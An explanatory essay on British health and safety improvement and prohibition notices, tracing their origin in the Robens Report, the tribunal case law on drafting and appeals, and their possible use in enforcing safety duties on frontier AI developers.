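# Improvement and prohibition notices as tools for enforcing AI safety duties

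## General safety duties and the problem of enforcing them

Improvement and prohibition notices are written orders that safety inspectors in Great Britain can serve on a business without first going to court. An improvement notice requires the business to fix a breach of safety law within a stated period. A prohibition notice requires it to stop an activity that risks serious personal injury, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Parliament created both in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, and inspectors now use them in workplaces from corner shops to nuclear power stations.

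Lawmakers have begun to place safety duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and need a way to enforce them. American states rely mainly on civil suits, in which a state's attorney general asks a court to make a company pay a penalty or change what it is doing. With a British improvement or prohibition notice, an official gives the instruction first, and the business can challenge it afterwards. Parliament adopted this arrangement to deal with the extreme breadth of the main duties in British safety law.

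### What a general duty requires

A general duty is a legal duty to achieve a result, such as reasonable safety, without rules on how to achieve it. Lawyers call the person or company with this duty the duty holder. Section 2 of the 1974 Act places a general duty on every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". It lists some topics that the duty covers, including machinery, the handling of substances, training and supervision, but sets no standards for them, such as how high a guard rail must be.

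Section 3 extends the duty to people who do not work for the employer. A business must operate without exposing them to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. This is the closer parallel for AI, since most people a model might harm do not work for the company that made it. The duty is also very wide. Myers (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, a history by former staff of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, recalls hard decisions about clinical judgement, deaths in custody, cliffs and dangerous leisure pursuits. As early as 1975 the employment secretary, Michael Foot, wrote a letter setting out where HSE should and should not concentrate its efforts.

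The alternative is a prescriptive duty. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives as examples a fixed numerical limit on radiation dose and a requirement to consult a named party. A duty holder can check its compliance with either fairly easily, but it takes more work to establish whether it has done what is "reasonably practicable".

The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The duty holder must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives two extreme examples (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a term for much the same standard). Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent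 an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, this test can require a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits, and the bigger the risk, the bigger that excess can be.

Inspectors usually skip this calculation and compare what a business does with "good practice", which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines as standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law. These can come from official codes, HSE guidance, technical standards or established industry practice. HSE consults employers, unions, suppliers and others to decide what qualifies. A stricter standard does not become good practice just because a few firms have adopted it, and HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it.

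Relying on established good practice works for ladders and lathes, where there are decades of experience to draw on. A new technology may have no relevant good practice, in which case the duty holder and the inspector have to go back to first principles and weigh each further precaution against its cost. Where the potential consequences are serious, this may require a formal cost-benefit analysis, which HSE warns involves many assumptions and uncertainties. HSE first published its guidelines for inspectors on these judgements in 2001, and as of HSE (2025) it was reviewing them.

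### Why such a duty is hard to enforce

The great advantage of a general duty is that it covers hazards Parliament never thought of. But nobody knows exactly what the duty requires in a given case until someone with authority decides. A criminal court can decide, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

The law gives prosecutors a good deal of help. Breach of section 2 or 3 is a crime. In *R v Chargot Ltd*, the House of Lords held that the prosecution has to prove only that the employer did not achieve the result those sections describe, and need not identify specific breaches (as summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, 2008). Under section 40 of the Act, the accused must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

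Defendants have argued that this offends the presumption of innocence. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal refused to reopen the point, relying on the earlier *R v Davies*, in which a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor to death. One reason the judges gave in *Davies* was that the defendant knows the relevant facts. Another was that in complicated cases, potentially the most serious ones, the defendant may hold the only relevant expertise. That could easily be true of a company training an AI model more capable than any before it.

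But a reversed burden of proof helps only at trial, and it gives a business no advance guidance on what to do. Trials are also slow. In 2015, a resident of a nursing home run by AH Ltd died after scalding water entered her bath. The prosecution's case was that suitable, well-maintained mixer valves would have prevented the death. The trial was not due to start until October 2021.

Uncertainty can also lead duty holders to take excessive precautions. In its report to the British government, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained that regulators too often tell a company that its design is "not good enough" without saying what would be. Companies then pay for extra precautions because that seems cheaper than arguing. In one example, the designers of a reactor added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose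 limit. The Taskforce was looking for ways to make nuclear power cheaper and quicker to build, so its examples are one-sided, but the mechanism is plausible and would apply to any duty that the regulator will not spell out.

Even the basic test is in dispute, so more than 75 years after *Edwards*, duty holders still cannot be sure how much the law requires of them. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a judge in Britain's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording, as Nail (2025) notes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found the case law inconsistent and recommended replacing the test with one of plain proportionality. *Building our nuclear nation* (Minhinick, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, though not always in the form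 proposed, and promised any necessary legislation before the end of 2027. *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, by the law firm Reed Smith, adds that ministers plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that they intend to keep the phrase the Taskforce wanted to drop.

### The Robens Report

British officials encountered the limits of prosecution well before the 1974 Act. In May 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the law on safety at work. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), is usually called the Robens Report.

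The committee found that factory inspectors made about 300,000 visits in 1970. The inspectors themselves said they found several breaches they could have prosecuted on nearly every visit, but they prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences. The average fine for safety and health offences under the Factories Act that year was £40, which was unlikely to burden even the smallest firm.

Robens and his colleagues concluded from those figures that prosecution should be reserved for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury, and that the maximum fines should be raised considerably. They thought most breaches came from carelessness, ignorance, poor supervision or inefficiency, and that a criminal court is concerned more with the event than with the weakness that caused it. Preparing cases also took time that inspectors could have spent on prevention. The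 fines were too small to trouble the few employers who did deserve punishment, particularly the larger firms.

Inspectors already had some power in the ordinary case, where a workplace is unsafe and somebody needs to make the employer fix it. Under two sections of the Factories Act they could ask a court to prohibit the use of dangerous plant or order repairs, but in 1970 they made only four applications under one section and eight under the other. The committee thought the powers were too narrow, often too drastic, and unfamiliar to inspectors. It gave the example of a London asbestos firm whose employees won very substantial damages in 1970 for asbestosis, a lung disease. Inspectors had visited the firm many times between 1953 and 1968, knew that conditions were unsatisfactory, and successfully prosecuted it in 1964, but they apparently never asked a court to order it to put things right.

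The committee proposed letting inspectors give the order themselves. An Improvement Notice would tell the employer which faults to remedy, or what programme of work to carry out, and by when. An employer who disagreed would have about a week to appeal to an industrial tribunal, which would have both legal and industrial knowledge and could bring in independent scientists or engineers. If the employer neither won the appeal nor did the work, the case would go to a criminal court, which would consider only whether the employer had complied with the notice. Unless the employer could show that it had, a penalty would follow automatically, and the committee suggested a fine for each further day of delay.

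This division of labour addresses the central problem with general duties, which is that someone has to decide what "reasonably practicable" means for a particular machine in a particular factory. Under the committee's scheme, an inspector would make that decision early, and a notice would tell the employer, in the committee's words, "quite clearly where he stood". People who understood the machinery would hear any dispute about the decision. If the case later reached a criminal court, the court would only have to settle a simple question of fact.

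For more serious cases it proposed a Prohibition Notice, which would normally take effect only if the employer missed a deadline for remedial work. If danger was imminent, the inspector could stop the activity at once, and the ban would stay in force while the employer asked a court to lift it.

These powers were the coercive part of a report that mostly argued for less policing. Its "most fundamental conclusion" was that outside agencies could do only so much to raise standards, and that industry needed to regulate itself more effectively. Inspectors would start with advice, backed by pressure, a combination that theorists of regulation later drew as a pyramid. The committee anticipated the objection that inspectors who rarely used their old powers might rarely use the new ones. It replied, without much evidence, that clear policy and good training would overcome any hesitation.

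### How the 1974 Act adopted the notices

In March 1973 the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told the House of Commons that the government had accepted the principle of the report (Hansard, 1973). Parliament put improvement notices into section 21 of the Act that followed, prohibition notices into section 22 and appeals into section 24. The Act went further in one respect than the Robens committee, which had wanted inspectors to obtain a court order before anyone could go to prison for ignoring a prohibition. Under the Act, failure to comply with a notice is itself a crime. Myers therefore considers the usual description of the notices as "administrative" sanctions misleading.

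The committee was right to be optimistic about inspectors. Before 1974, inspectors obtained only a handful of court orders a year. Myers reports that the number of notices grew into the thousands, with few appeals and fewer successful ones, and calls the notices a very effective innovation. That is the view of people who spent their careers at HSE. The volume of notices shows that inspectors found them usable, but it does not show that they prevented injuries.

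Four kinds of body issue them today:

- HSE covers most industrial and higher-risk workplaces.
- Local authorities cover lower-risk ones such as offices, shops and restaurants.
- The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which became independent of HSE in 2014, covers nuclear sites.
- The rail regulator, now called the Office of Rail and Road, covers the railways.

The Act's duties apply to the Crown, but its enforcement powers do not, so the only notice HSE can serve on a government department is a "Crown notice", which has no judicial force.

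### The same problem in AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones in existence. Several laws identify these frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that developed it, while internal use is the developer's own use of its model, whether or not it has been released. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy and run it. These distinctions matter for any power to halt a model, because an order against deployment might leave internal use untouched, and an order to the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that other people already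 hold.

Lawmakers regulating frontier AI face much the same choice as British lawmakers did in the 1970s. They could set a principle, for instance that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, or a rule, such as a particular protocol for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Schuett and colleagues argue that rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are still at an early stage, they recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules over time.

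If lawmakers take that advice, they will create something close to a general duty, in a field with little of the recognised good practice that HSE inspectors rely on. Under HSE's approach, an inspector could not hold one developer to a stricter standard merely because a rival had adopted it. Someone would have to judge whether the standard was reasonably practicable, which takes expertise. The Robens Report observed that respect for an inspector depends primarily on technical competence. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and they call for urgently building regulatory capacity. But they think regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules for it, and an inspector's work in issuing a notice is mostly that kind of assessment.

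Ways of enforcing a safety duty differ in who can make a developer change its conduct, how fast, and on what evidence. Under the 1974 Act, an inspector can order the change on professional judgement, with immediate effect if the danger is grave enough, though a tribunal can later overturn the order. In a civil suit, the attorney general must first gather evidence, and a judge then decides, usually after hearing both sides.

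## Improvement notices: orders to put something right

An inspector who finds something wrong in a workplace can give advice instead of serving a notice. Advice is the mildest response, and can be spoken on the spot or sent in a letter afterwards. According to HSE's *What is fee for intervention?*, the business pays nothing for it. Advice creates no new obligation. The business must still obey the underlying law, but it can do so in a different way from the one the inspector suggested.

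The next step up is a notification of contravention, a formal letter that HSE sends when an inspector finds a "material breach". This is a breach that the inspector considers serious enough to write to the business and require action. The inspector must identify the law, explain why they think the business has broken it, and tell the business that it owes a fee. The fee covers the whole original visit, not just the time spent on the breach, plus time for reports, specialist advice and helping to put things right. The rate is £188 an hour, according to HSE (2026), up from £183 before April 2026. Even government departments have to pay, although HSE cannot serve them with a legally binding notice.

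Ignoring a notification of contravention is not itself an offence. But the business still owes the fee, and HSE can prosecute it for the breach the inspector identified. Where an inspector finds a breach but serves no notice, HSE's *Types of notice* allows a further warning that, if the breach continues, HSE will cite this in any later prosecution as a reason for a heavier sentence.

### What the inspector must write

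A business that does not comply with an improvement notice commits a crime. Under section 21 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector can serve one if, in their opinion, someone is breaking safety law or has broken it in circumstances that make it likely that the breach will continue or happen again. HSE expects that opinion to rest on reasonable grounds. Its *Conditions for a valid notice* tells inspectors to gather any photographs and statements they need before serving the notice, because people may stop cooperating afterwards.

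In the notice, the inspector must:

- state the opinion that the person is breaking, or has broken, the law;
- specify which legal provisions;
- give the reasons for that opinion;
- require the person to remedy the breach, or whatever is causing it, by a stated date.

That date must be at least 21 days away because the business has 21 days to appeal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal has dealt with the appeal. Beyond that minimum, HSE's *Drafting notices* calls for the shortest realistic period, taking into account how long new equipment takes to arrive and whether the business already knew about the problem. Inspectors should normally discuss the contents and the date with the business beforehand.

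The notice has to require something the business can finish. An inspector can order a factory to fit a guard to a machine by a certain date, but cannot order it to keep the guard in good condition, because that job never ends. Instead, HSE orders the factory to set up a maintenance system by the date. Each notice should also cover only one requirement, so an inspector who wants both a guard and a system for making sure people use it should serve two notices.

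A notice does not have to specify a single location. For a travelling fairground ride, the inspector can write "at any site in Great Britain". An inspector who cannot tell how many of a company's sites have the same fault can leave the location out.

### The schedule, the deadline and the penalty

Under section 23, the inspector may add directions on how to remedy the breach, usually in a schedule attached to the notice. HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices – effective drafting and service* tells inspectors to include a schedule unless they have very good reasons not to. The directions can refer to an Approved Code of Practice, an official guide to complying with a particular set of duties, but the business must remain free to choose another remedy. HSE has therefore agreed a standard phrase with its lawyers, allowing "any other equally effective measures". Inspectors may not use the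 schedule to demand more than the law requires. If they would like the business to go further, they can say so in a covering letter, but only as guidance.

The schedule turns a general duty into a specific instruction. An employer has to fit a particular kind of guard by a particular date, or do something just as good, rather than work out for itself what is reasonably practicable. The general duty still applies, but the employer now knows what one official with enforcement powers thinks it requires.

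The inspector can extend the deadline, even after it has passed, as long as no appeal is under way. But HSE discourages late extensions, and says it should ordinarily consider prosecuting a business that misses the deadline without asking for more time. It suggests inspectors visit shortly before the deadline, so that they can grant any extension before it passes, and plan a second visit immediately after the deadline to collect any evidence of non-compliance. An inspector can also withdraw the notice before the deadline, for instance if it contained a mistake or new information has emerged. HSE publishes its notices on a public register, which gives companies another reason to take them seriously. The law firm Gateley points out that customers often ask companies bidding for contracts about prohibition notices in particular.

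Failure to comply is an offence under section 33(1)(g) of the Act. The law firm Birkett Long's guide, *enforcement action*, gives the possible punishment as an unlimited fine or a prison sentence. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets a similar penalty for breaching the general duties themselves, with up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. The lower criminal courts could once fine a company no more than £20,000 per offence, but that cap applies only to offences before 12 March 2015, according to the rail regulator ORR's *Health and safety enforcement penalties*. A business that complies may still be punished for the original breach, since HSE warns inspectors in *Improvement and prohibition notices* that the facts behind a notice may also lead to a prosecution.

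### Asbestos under the Tyne: a worked example

In *MWH UK Ltd v Wise (HM Inspector of Health & Safety)*, the High Court judge Popplewell (2014) set out the history of one notice in unusual detail. Northumbrian Water was refurbishing a 500-metre service tunnel that runs under the River Tyne and connects two sewage treatment works. It had hired MWH as safety co-ordinator for the planning stage. The construction regulations of the time required MWH to collect safety information for the contractors and advise Northumbrian Water about any significant gaps in it.

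The file had a large gap because its asbestos surveys were of a less thorough type, suitable for managing a building but not for major works. One of them, from 2006, included a recommendation for a fully intrusive survey before any major refurbishment. MWH included that document in the file it gave to contractors in 2009 and 2010, but did not specifically tell Northumbrian Water to commission the intrusive survey. In May 2010 a specialist firm tested three joints in the tunnel and found no asbestos. A year later, workers were shotblasting pipes from the project when it emerged that the pipe lining contained asbestos fibres. Work stopped on about 5 May 2011.

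HSE served improvement notices on the main contractor, two subcontractors and MWH. The inspector, Victoria Wise, met MWH's representative on 28 October 2011 and served MWH's notice on 7 November. She cited the general duties in sections 2 and 3 of the Act and two of the construction regulations, one on giving the client suitable advice and one on competence. Her stated reason was that MWH had collected the survey reports without being competent to advise whether they were adequate. The schedule required MWH to train the staff who assess asbestos surveys, using a trainer with practical experience, or to comply "by some equally effective means". The deadline was 6 January 2012, 60 days after service.

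The dangerous work had stopped six months earlier, and the notice was aimed at MWH's future projects. The Robens committee wanted this kind of enforcement, which addresses the weakness behind an accident and not just the accident.

But the inspector had misidentified the weakness. MWH appealed on 28 November, and an employment tribunal heard five days of evidence the following September. The tribunal agreed that MWH had broken the law by failing to give the advice, but not that more training would help, because MWH's staff had evidently known that a full survey was necessary. MWH lacked a system to make sure that somebody told the client. In December 2012 the tribunal upheld the notice but changed the stated reason, and left HSE and MWH to agree a new schedule.

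MWH appealed again, and Popplewell dismissed the appeal on 24 February 2014. He held that a tribunal must form its own view of what caused a breach, because the notice is meant to prevent a repetition. By then, more than two years after Wise served the notice, the parties still had not discussed the new schedule, and nobody had written down what MWH was supposed to do.

Other disputes have also been slow. In Employment Tribunals (Scotland)'s *Stevenson Avonbridge Ltd v HSE 4103144.2019 Final Hearing Judgment*, a tribunal cancelled a notice that an inspector had served on a haulage company on 1 March 2019, but the hearings did not finish until 31 December 2020. The parties can shorten a dispute by agreeing on new wording, as in Employment Tribunals' *MV Kelly Ltd v Health and Safety Excecutive 1302087 2018 Consent*, where the tribunal approved an amended notice without a hearing. Still, a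 recipient determined to fight a notice may not have to change anything until long after the 21-day minimum period.

### How clear a notice has to be

MWH's lawyer relied heavily on *BT Fleet Ltd v McKenna*, a 2005 High Court decision that remains the best-known case on badly drafted notices. According to a report in the trade magazine *Building*, a worker had hurt himself lifting a tyre onto a tyre-changing machine. The inspector served a notice requiring BT Fleet to provide mechanical lifting aids or use "any other equally effective means". At the tribunal, HSE conceded that insisting on lifting aids was unreasonable. The tribunal tried to save the notice by adding that training and supervision would also count.

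The High Court cancelled the notice. The judge held that a business must be able to tell from the notice what it has done wrong, why that is a breach, and what the inspector expects it to do about it. BT Fleet could not have guessed from the original wording that training would satisfy the inspector. HSE argued that a flawed schedule should not invalidate the notice because the law did not require a schedule at all. The judge held that a schedule is optional, but once included it is part of the notice, and confusion in it can make the whole notice invalid.

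Popplewell read this decision narrowly. In his view, the breach alleged against BT Fleet was lifting wheels by hand, and training people to lift wheels by hand could not remedy that. MWH's breach was a failure to give advice, which remained a breach whether the cause was ignorance or disorganisation, so a tribunal could correct the remedy in MWH's notice without contradicting the rest of it. This seems right, and it means that a tribunal will often be able to correct a notice when the inspector has identified a real breach but proposed the wrong remedy.

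But HSE warns its inspectors about *Chilcott v Thermal Transfer Ltd*, in which the inspector complained that a company had no method statement, a written plan for doing a job safely. The company did have one, but had failed to make sure that workers followed it. The court held that the notice could not be upheld.

These cases leave inspectors in a slightly awkward position when they are sure that something is dangerous but don't know how to fix it. HSE advises in its drafting guidance that, if it is hard to identify which reasonably practicable steps a business has failed to take, the existence of a risk should be enough to uphold the notice. The business would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done more. But HSE also wants the recipient to be able to tell when it has complied, without waiting for the inspector's approval. That is much harder for a hazard that nobody yet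 knows how to control than for a missing guard rail. An inspector could order the business to investigate the hazard and produce a plan by a given date, if the law already required it to do so.

### Five notices at a temple in Irvine

A notice can also fail because the inspector served it on the wrong recipient. *Singh v HSE*, which the Employment Tribunals (Scotland) heard in August 2021, concerned a new Sikh temple in Irvine that volunteers were building as an act of religious service. After complaints from the public in September 2020, HSE served notices on the town's existing temple because it believed that temple was the client for the project. The existing temple appealed and produced minutes showing that its trustees had voted in January 2020 to suspend their donations. HSE accepted that the temple was probably no longer the client and withdrew the notices.

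Inspectors returned on 16 March 2021 and found people working on the roof without proper protection against falls. They served three prohibition notices on Baldev Singh, who had obtained the planning permission and seemed to be in charge. Three days later, one of the inspectors sent him five improvement notices.

At the hearing, HSE's barrister said HSE would not defend the first four notices. The tribunal cancelled them by consent and made no findings, so the reasons are not public. It upheld the fifth unchanged. In that notice, the inspector had alleged that Singh was a contractor who had failed to plan, manage and monitor the construction work to keep it safe. Singh had until 13 April 2021 to take the steps listed in a schedule.

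Singh's representative argued that volunteers are not "at work", because the 1974 Act defines work as something done by employees and the self-employed. The tribunal agreed that the Act defines it this way, but held that the construction regulations use the word in its ordinary sense, which includes unpaid work. Under those regulations, a contractor is anyone who carries out construction work in the course of a business or other undertaking, whether or not for profit. Singh accepted that he did some of the building work, and he offered no evidence that he had planned or managed it safely. It did not matter that other volunteers might have the same duty.

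### No breach, no notice

The main weakness of improvement notices is that an inspector cannot serve one unless somebody has broken the law, as the argument over the word "work" shows. HSE's barrister conceded that the Act's general duties did not apply to Singh, and the tribunal deleted a reference to them from one of the prohibition notices. If the construction regulations had not covered volunteers either, the improvement notice would have failed, however dangerous the site was.

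Section 21 also does not cover a first breach that has yet to happen, even if the inspector is confident that it will. Some breaches end before the business has to fix them. HSE notes that a construction job may finish before the deadline in an improvement notice, or before a tribunal has heard an appeal. If the risk is not serious enough for a prohibition notice, the inspector can only remind the business of its duties and threaten to mention the matter in any future prosecution.

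In ordinary workplaces, the general duties make up for much of this. Under section 3, a business breaks the law as soon as it exposes the public to a risk it could reasonably have avoided, so an inspector does not have to wait for an injury or find a specific rule against the practice. The power would be far weaker under a narrower law. If an AI statute required a developer only to publish a safety plan and follow it, an official could use an improvement notice to make the developer publish or follow the plan, but not to make it write a better one.

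## Prohibition notices: orders to stop, and appeals against them

Under section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector can issue a prohibition notice if they believe that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, or will involve one if it goes ahead. Unlike an improvement notice, a prohibition notice does not require a breach of the law. An inspector could forbid a factory to switch on a newly installed machine before it is first used.

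The power to issue a prohibition notice has limits. Safety law must apply to the activity, either already or once it starts, and the notice must go to somebody who carries on the activity or controls it. The risk must be of serious injury to a person, so a threat to property or money alone would not qualify. But section 22 sets no minimum probability, and it does not matter who is at risk. In the employment tribunal case *Mr Shabir Ahmed and Miss Bethany Ahmed v Tania Bernice Shiffer* (2023), a man renovating a Yorkshire shop that had unsupported chimney masonry objected that he had no employees. The tribunal answered that he was a person himself, and that somebody else had worked there too.

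### What the notice forbids, and for how long

The inspector must state their opinion in the notice and identify what is creating the risk. If the inspector also thinks the business is breaking the law, they must name the provision and give reasons. The notice forbids the activity until the business has fixed these problems.

The ban can start at once or at the end of a stated period. Under the present wording, which dates from 1987, the inspector chooses between the two, whereas the Robens committee wanted immediate bans only for imminent danger. A delayed ban makes sense when stopping an activity abruptly would be dangerous.

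A business does not need permission to restart work once it has fixed the problem. In the Employment Tribunals case *Clancy Docwra Limited v Health and Safety Executive HM Inspector Mark Welsh*, an inspector happened to see two men working in a trench in Lincolnshire in June 2022. He thought the sides might collapse and served a notice stopping all work in the trench. The next day the contractor's team cut the sides back into steps and carried on. However, a business that restarts when it wrongly believes it has fixed the problem risks committing a crime, so it has good reason to check with the inspector first.

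Defying a prohibition notice is the same offence as defying an improvement notice and carries the same penalties. An inspector can withdraw a delayed notice before it takes effect, but the Act gives no power to withdraw an immediate one. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited*, the Supreme Court judge Black (2018) concluded that a business can apparently get rid of an immediate notice only by appealing, even if it has since completely convinced the inspector that there was no danger.

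### The notice after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash

On 5 October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington station in London. Railtrack, which owned and operated the track and signals, gave formal undertakings about the use of signals thought to be unsafe, but an inspector still served a prohibition notice. Railtrack appealed, arguing that section 22 covers only "activities" and that there were none to prohibit after the crash.

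The High Court judge, Sullivan, rejected this argument in *Railtrack Plc v Smallwood* (2001). He thought courts should read section 22 in light of its purpose, which is to protect the public. As Law Gazette's *Health and Safety* summarises the ruling, an activity interrupted by a major accident is still an activity. A tribunal has to look at all the circumstances, including the reasons for the pause, to decide whether the activity has really ended. The inspector could therefore act as long as there was a risk, "however remote", that Railtrack would bring the infrastructure back into full use.

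There was very little chance that trains would run before the repairs. Collins (2014), in the later High Court judgment *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague*, notes that this was called "unthinkable" in the Railtrack case. Sullivan nevertheless saw value in a "belt and braces" approach that would reassure the public. So a company that has already stopped voluntarily, and promised not to restart, can still receive an order that makes restarting a crime. Under an equivalent law, an AI developer could not avoid such an order by voluntarily pausing a release.

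In *Nemein Limited v Health and Safety Executive*, an employment tribunal applied the same reasoning to a firm of eight people in Wales. Nemein designed products for the energy industry and had a small line for nickel-plating metal parts. When two inspectors visited in February 2020, the line was not running and its heating circuit was disconnected. But the process used ten chemicals, the written procedure covered only one of them, and a container of sulphuric acid stood under an eyewash station with nothing to catch a spill. The tribunal upheld the notice because Nemein intended to restart the line and could reconnect the heater at any time.

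The inspector in that case served the notice six days after the visit because she wanted to find out first which chemicals the firm was using and how dangerous they were. Nemein argued that nobody who feared a serious injury would have waited. The tribunal disagreed and held that she had acted as soon as was reasonably practicable. An inspector facing an unfamiliar technical hazard can therefore take some time to get expert advice without undermining the notice.

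### How an appeal works

The 21-day limit for appealing to an employment tribunal applies to both kinds of notice. According to HSE's *Notice of appeal*, the tribunal can accept a late appeal if it was not reasonably practicable to appeal in time. Under section 24 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the tribunal can cancel the notice or uphold it, with or without changes. Either side can then appeal to the High Court, but only on a point of law.

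The tribunal forms its own view of the facts, with due regard to the inspector's expertise, rather than only asking whether the inspector acted reasonably. The inspector must show that there was probably a risk of serious injury. As Howell (2021) explains in *Shiva Ltd v Boyd*, a business appealing against a prohibition notice does not have to show that its activity was safe. The business bears the burden of proof only if the dispute is about whether it took every reasonably practicable precaution, which it would also have to prove in a criminal trial.

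Section 24 lets the tribunal appoint expert assessors, much as the Robens committee proposed, but the tribunal normally hears employment disputes. The panel in Ahmed's case, a judge and two lay members, said it rarely dealt with questions about unsupported chimneys. It considered visiting the site but in the end relied on a structural engineer's evidence.

Ahmed's case also shows how a tribunal can correct a notice. The inspector had served it without visiting the shop, relying on what the council's building control officers told her. Her wording suggested that Ahmed had removed the chimneys' supports, but they had gone before he took over. The tribunal agreed that masonry might fall on someone, so it kept the ban but substituted an accurate description of the chimneys. It called a prohibition notice "draconian" and said the recipient therefore needs "absolute clarity" about the danger.

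An appeal against an improvement notice automatically suspends the notice while the appeal is pending, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the business asks the tribunal to suspend it and the tribunal agrees. The suspension then runs only from the date of the tribunal's decision. According to HSE's guide, businesses often comply with the notice regardless of the appeal.

An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice but not a prohibition notice, because the two deal with risks of different urgency. An inspector who serves an improvement notice has already accepted that the fault can continue for at least three weeks. But if an inspector is right that a trench is about to collapse, automatically suspending the order to stop work could kill somebody. A business must therefore obey a prohibition notice that may turn out to be wrong. In *Chevron*, both sides accepted that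 a business that defies a notice while it is in force commits a crime, even if a tribunal later cancels the notice.

### When the danger turns out not to have existed

If an inspector reasonably believes that something is dangerous, and later evidence shows that it was safe, a tribunal has to decide whether to judge the notice by what the inspector could have known or by what was true. English and Scottish courts disagreed until the Supreme Court settled the question.

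The English case began in December 2012, when three inspectors found exposed electrical conductors in a high-voltage room on a construction site in Leeds. The settings of the switch and its locks suggested that the conductors were dead. The keys were in a safe, and only three employees of the contractor, Rotary Yorkshire, had access to them. The inspectors believed that the power was off, but Rotary could not prove it because it had no record of a test and nobody authorised to do one was there that day. The lead inspector, Sarah Hague, banned all access to the room except to make the system safe. The next day an authorised person tested the conductors and confirmed that they had been dead during the visit.

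A tribunal upheld the notice but changed the reason for it. Hague had written that the conductors could become live, but the tribunal considered that risk negligible. Its substitute reason was that the conductors were exposed and nobody could prove them dead.

Collins cancelled the notice in 2014. He accepted that even a remote risk can justify a ban if it is more than fanciful or trivial. He relied on *Smallwood*, although the remote possibility in that case was that trains would run again, and nobody doubted the danger if they did. In Rotary's case the doubt was about whether there was any danger at all. Collins cancelled the notice because the inspectors would not have served it if Rotary had proved the conductors dead. They had a separate power to order that the room be left undisturbed, so they could have kept everyone out for a day and waited for the test. He thought Rotary could lose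 contracts because of a public record of the notice, and that inspectors should serve one only when it is clearly needed.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2015. According to Sackville Hamilton and Whitaker (2015), of the law firm Burges Salmon, the court held that the commercial harm to Rotary was irrelevant and that Hague did not have to use the milder power. Lord Justice Laws reasoned that inspectors may be dealing with an emergency and have to act on what they know, so the tribunal should consider only facts the inspector knew or ought to have known. Otherwise it might appear to criticise an inspector for serving a notice she had a duty to serve.

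The Scottish case concerned the oil company Chevron. In April 2013 an inspector named Conner and three specialist colleagues examined one of its North Sea installations, which people reached mainly by helicopter. The inspectors judged that corrosion had weakened the stairs and gratings leading to the helideck so badly that somebody might fall through. Conner served a prohibition notice, which stated that the condition of the steel "compromises safe evacuation".

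Chevron appealed in May. In July it had the metalwork taken off the installation and tested, and an expert reported the results the following March. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except one panel. An inspector had struck that panel with a fire-fighting axe during the inspection to see how corroded it was, and the damage made it impossible to tell whether the panel had been safe.

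The tribunal would have upheld the notice, with some changes, on the information that Conner had or should have had. But it took the test results into account, found that there had been no risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice. Scotland's highest civil court agreed that the tribunal could use the test results. Lord Carloway pointed out that people often appeal on the facts because the original decision-maker got them wrong. Under the English approach, a business that could prove such an error would still lose its appeal.

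In February 2018 the five Supreme Court judges unanimously agreed with the Scottish court. Black reasoned that an inspector needs only an opinion to issue a notice, but the business appeals against the notice, not the opinion. The tribunal must therefore decide whether the risk really existed when the inspector served the notice, and can use any relevant evidence. Because the tribunal assesses the risk at that time, a business cannot win merely by showing that it has since fixed the problem.

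HSE's side had argued that inspectors need to be able to act promptly. Black replied that they still could under the ruling, because a notice protects people as soon as the inspector serves it. She suggested that inspectors might even feel less inhibited, knowing that a tribunal could correct a mistake. HSE also worried that appeals would become slower and more expensive. She answered that the tribunal controls the timetable, and that a business under a ban has its own reasons to hurry.

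HSE also argued that the problem would not arise in practice, because an inspector who accepted the new evidence would not enforce the notice. Black rejected this for three reasons. The notice would still damage the company's reputation. The company could still be prosecuted, however unlikely that was. And the inspector might not accept the evidence, in which case somebody else would have to settle the dispute.

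Her argument is persuasive because a generous appeal does little harm to safety if the ban stays in place while the tribunal considers it. The ruling also made a practical difference. Gunnyeon (2018) observes in *HSE appeals* that notices had previously been hard to overturn even where a company could show there had been no risk. But later evidence still has to be good. Nemein submitted many documents after its inspection, but the directors had misidentified the pump they used to move chemicals, and the tribunal found nothing that showed the plating line had been safe.

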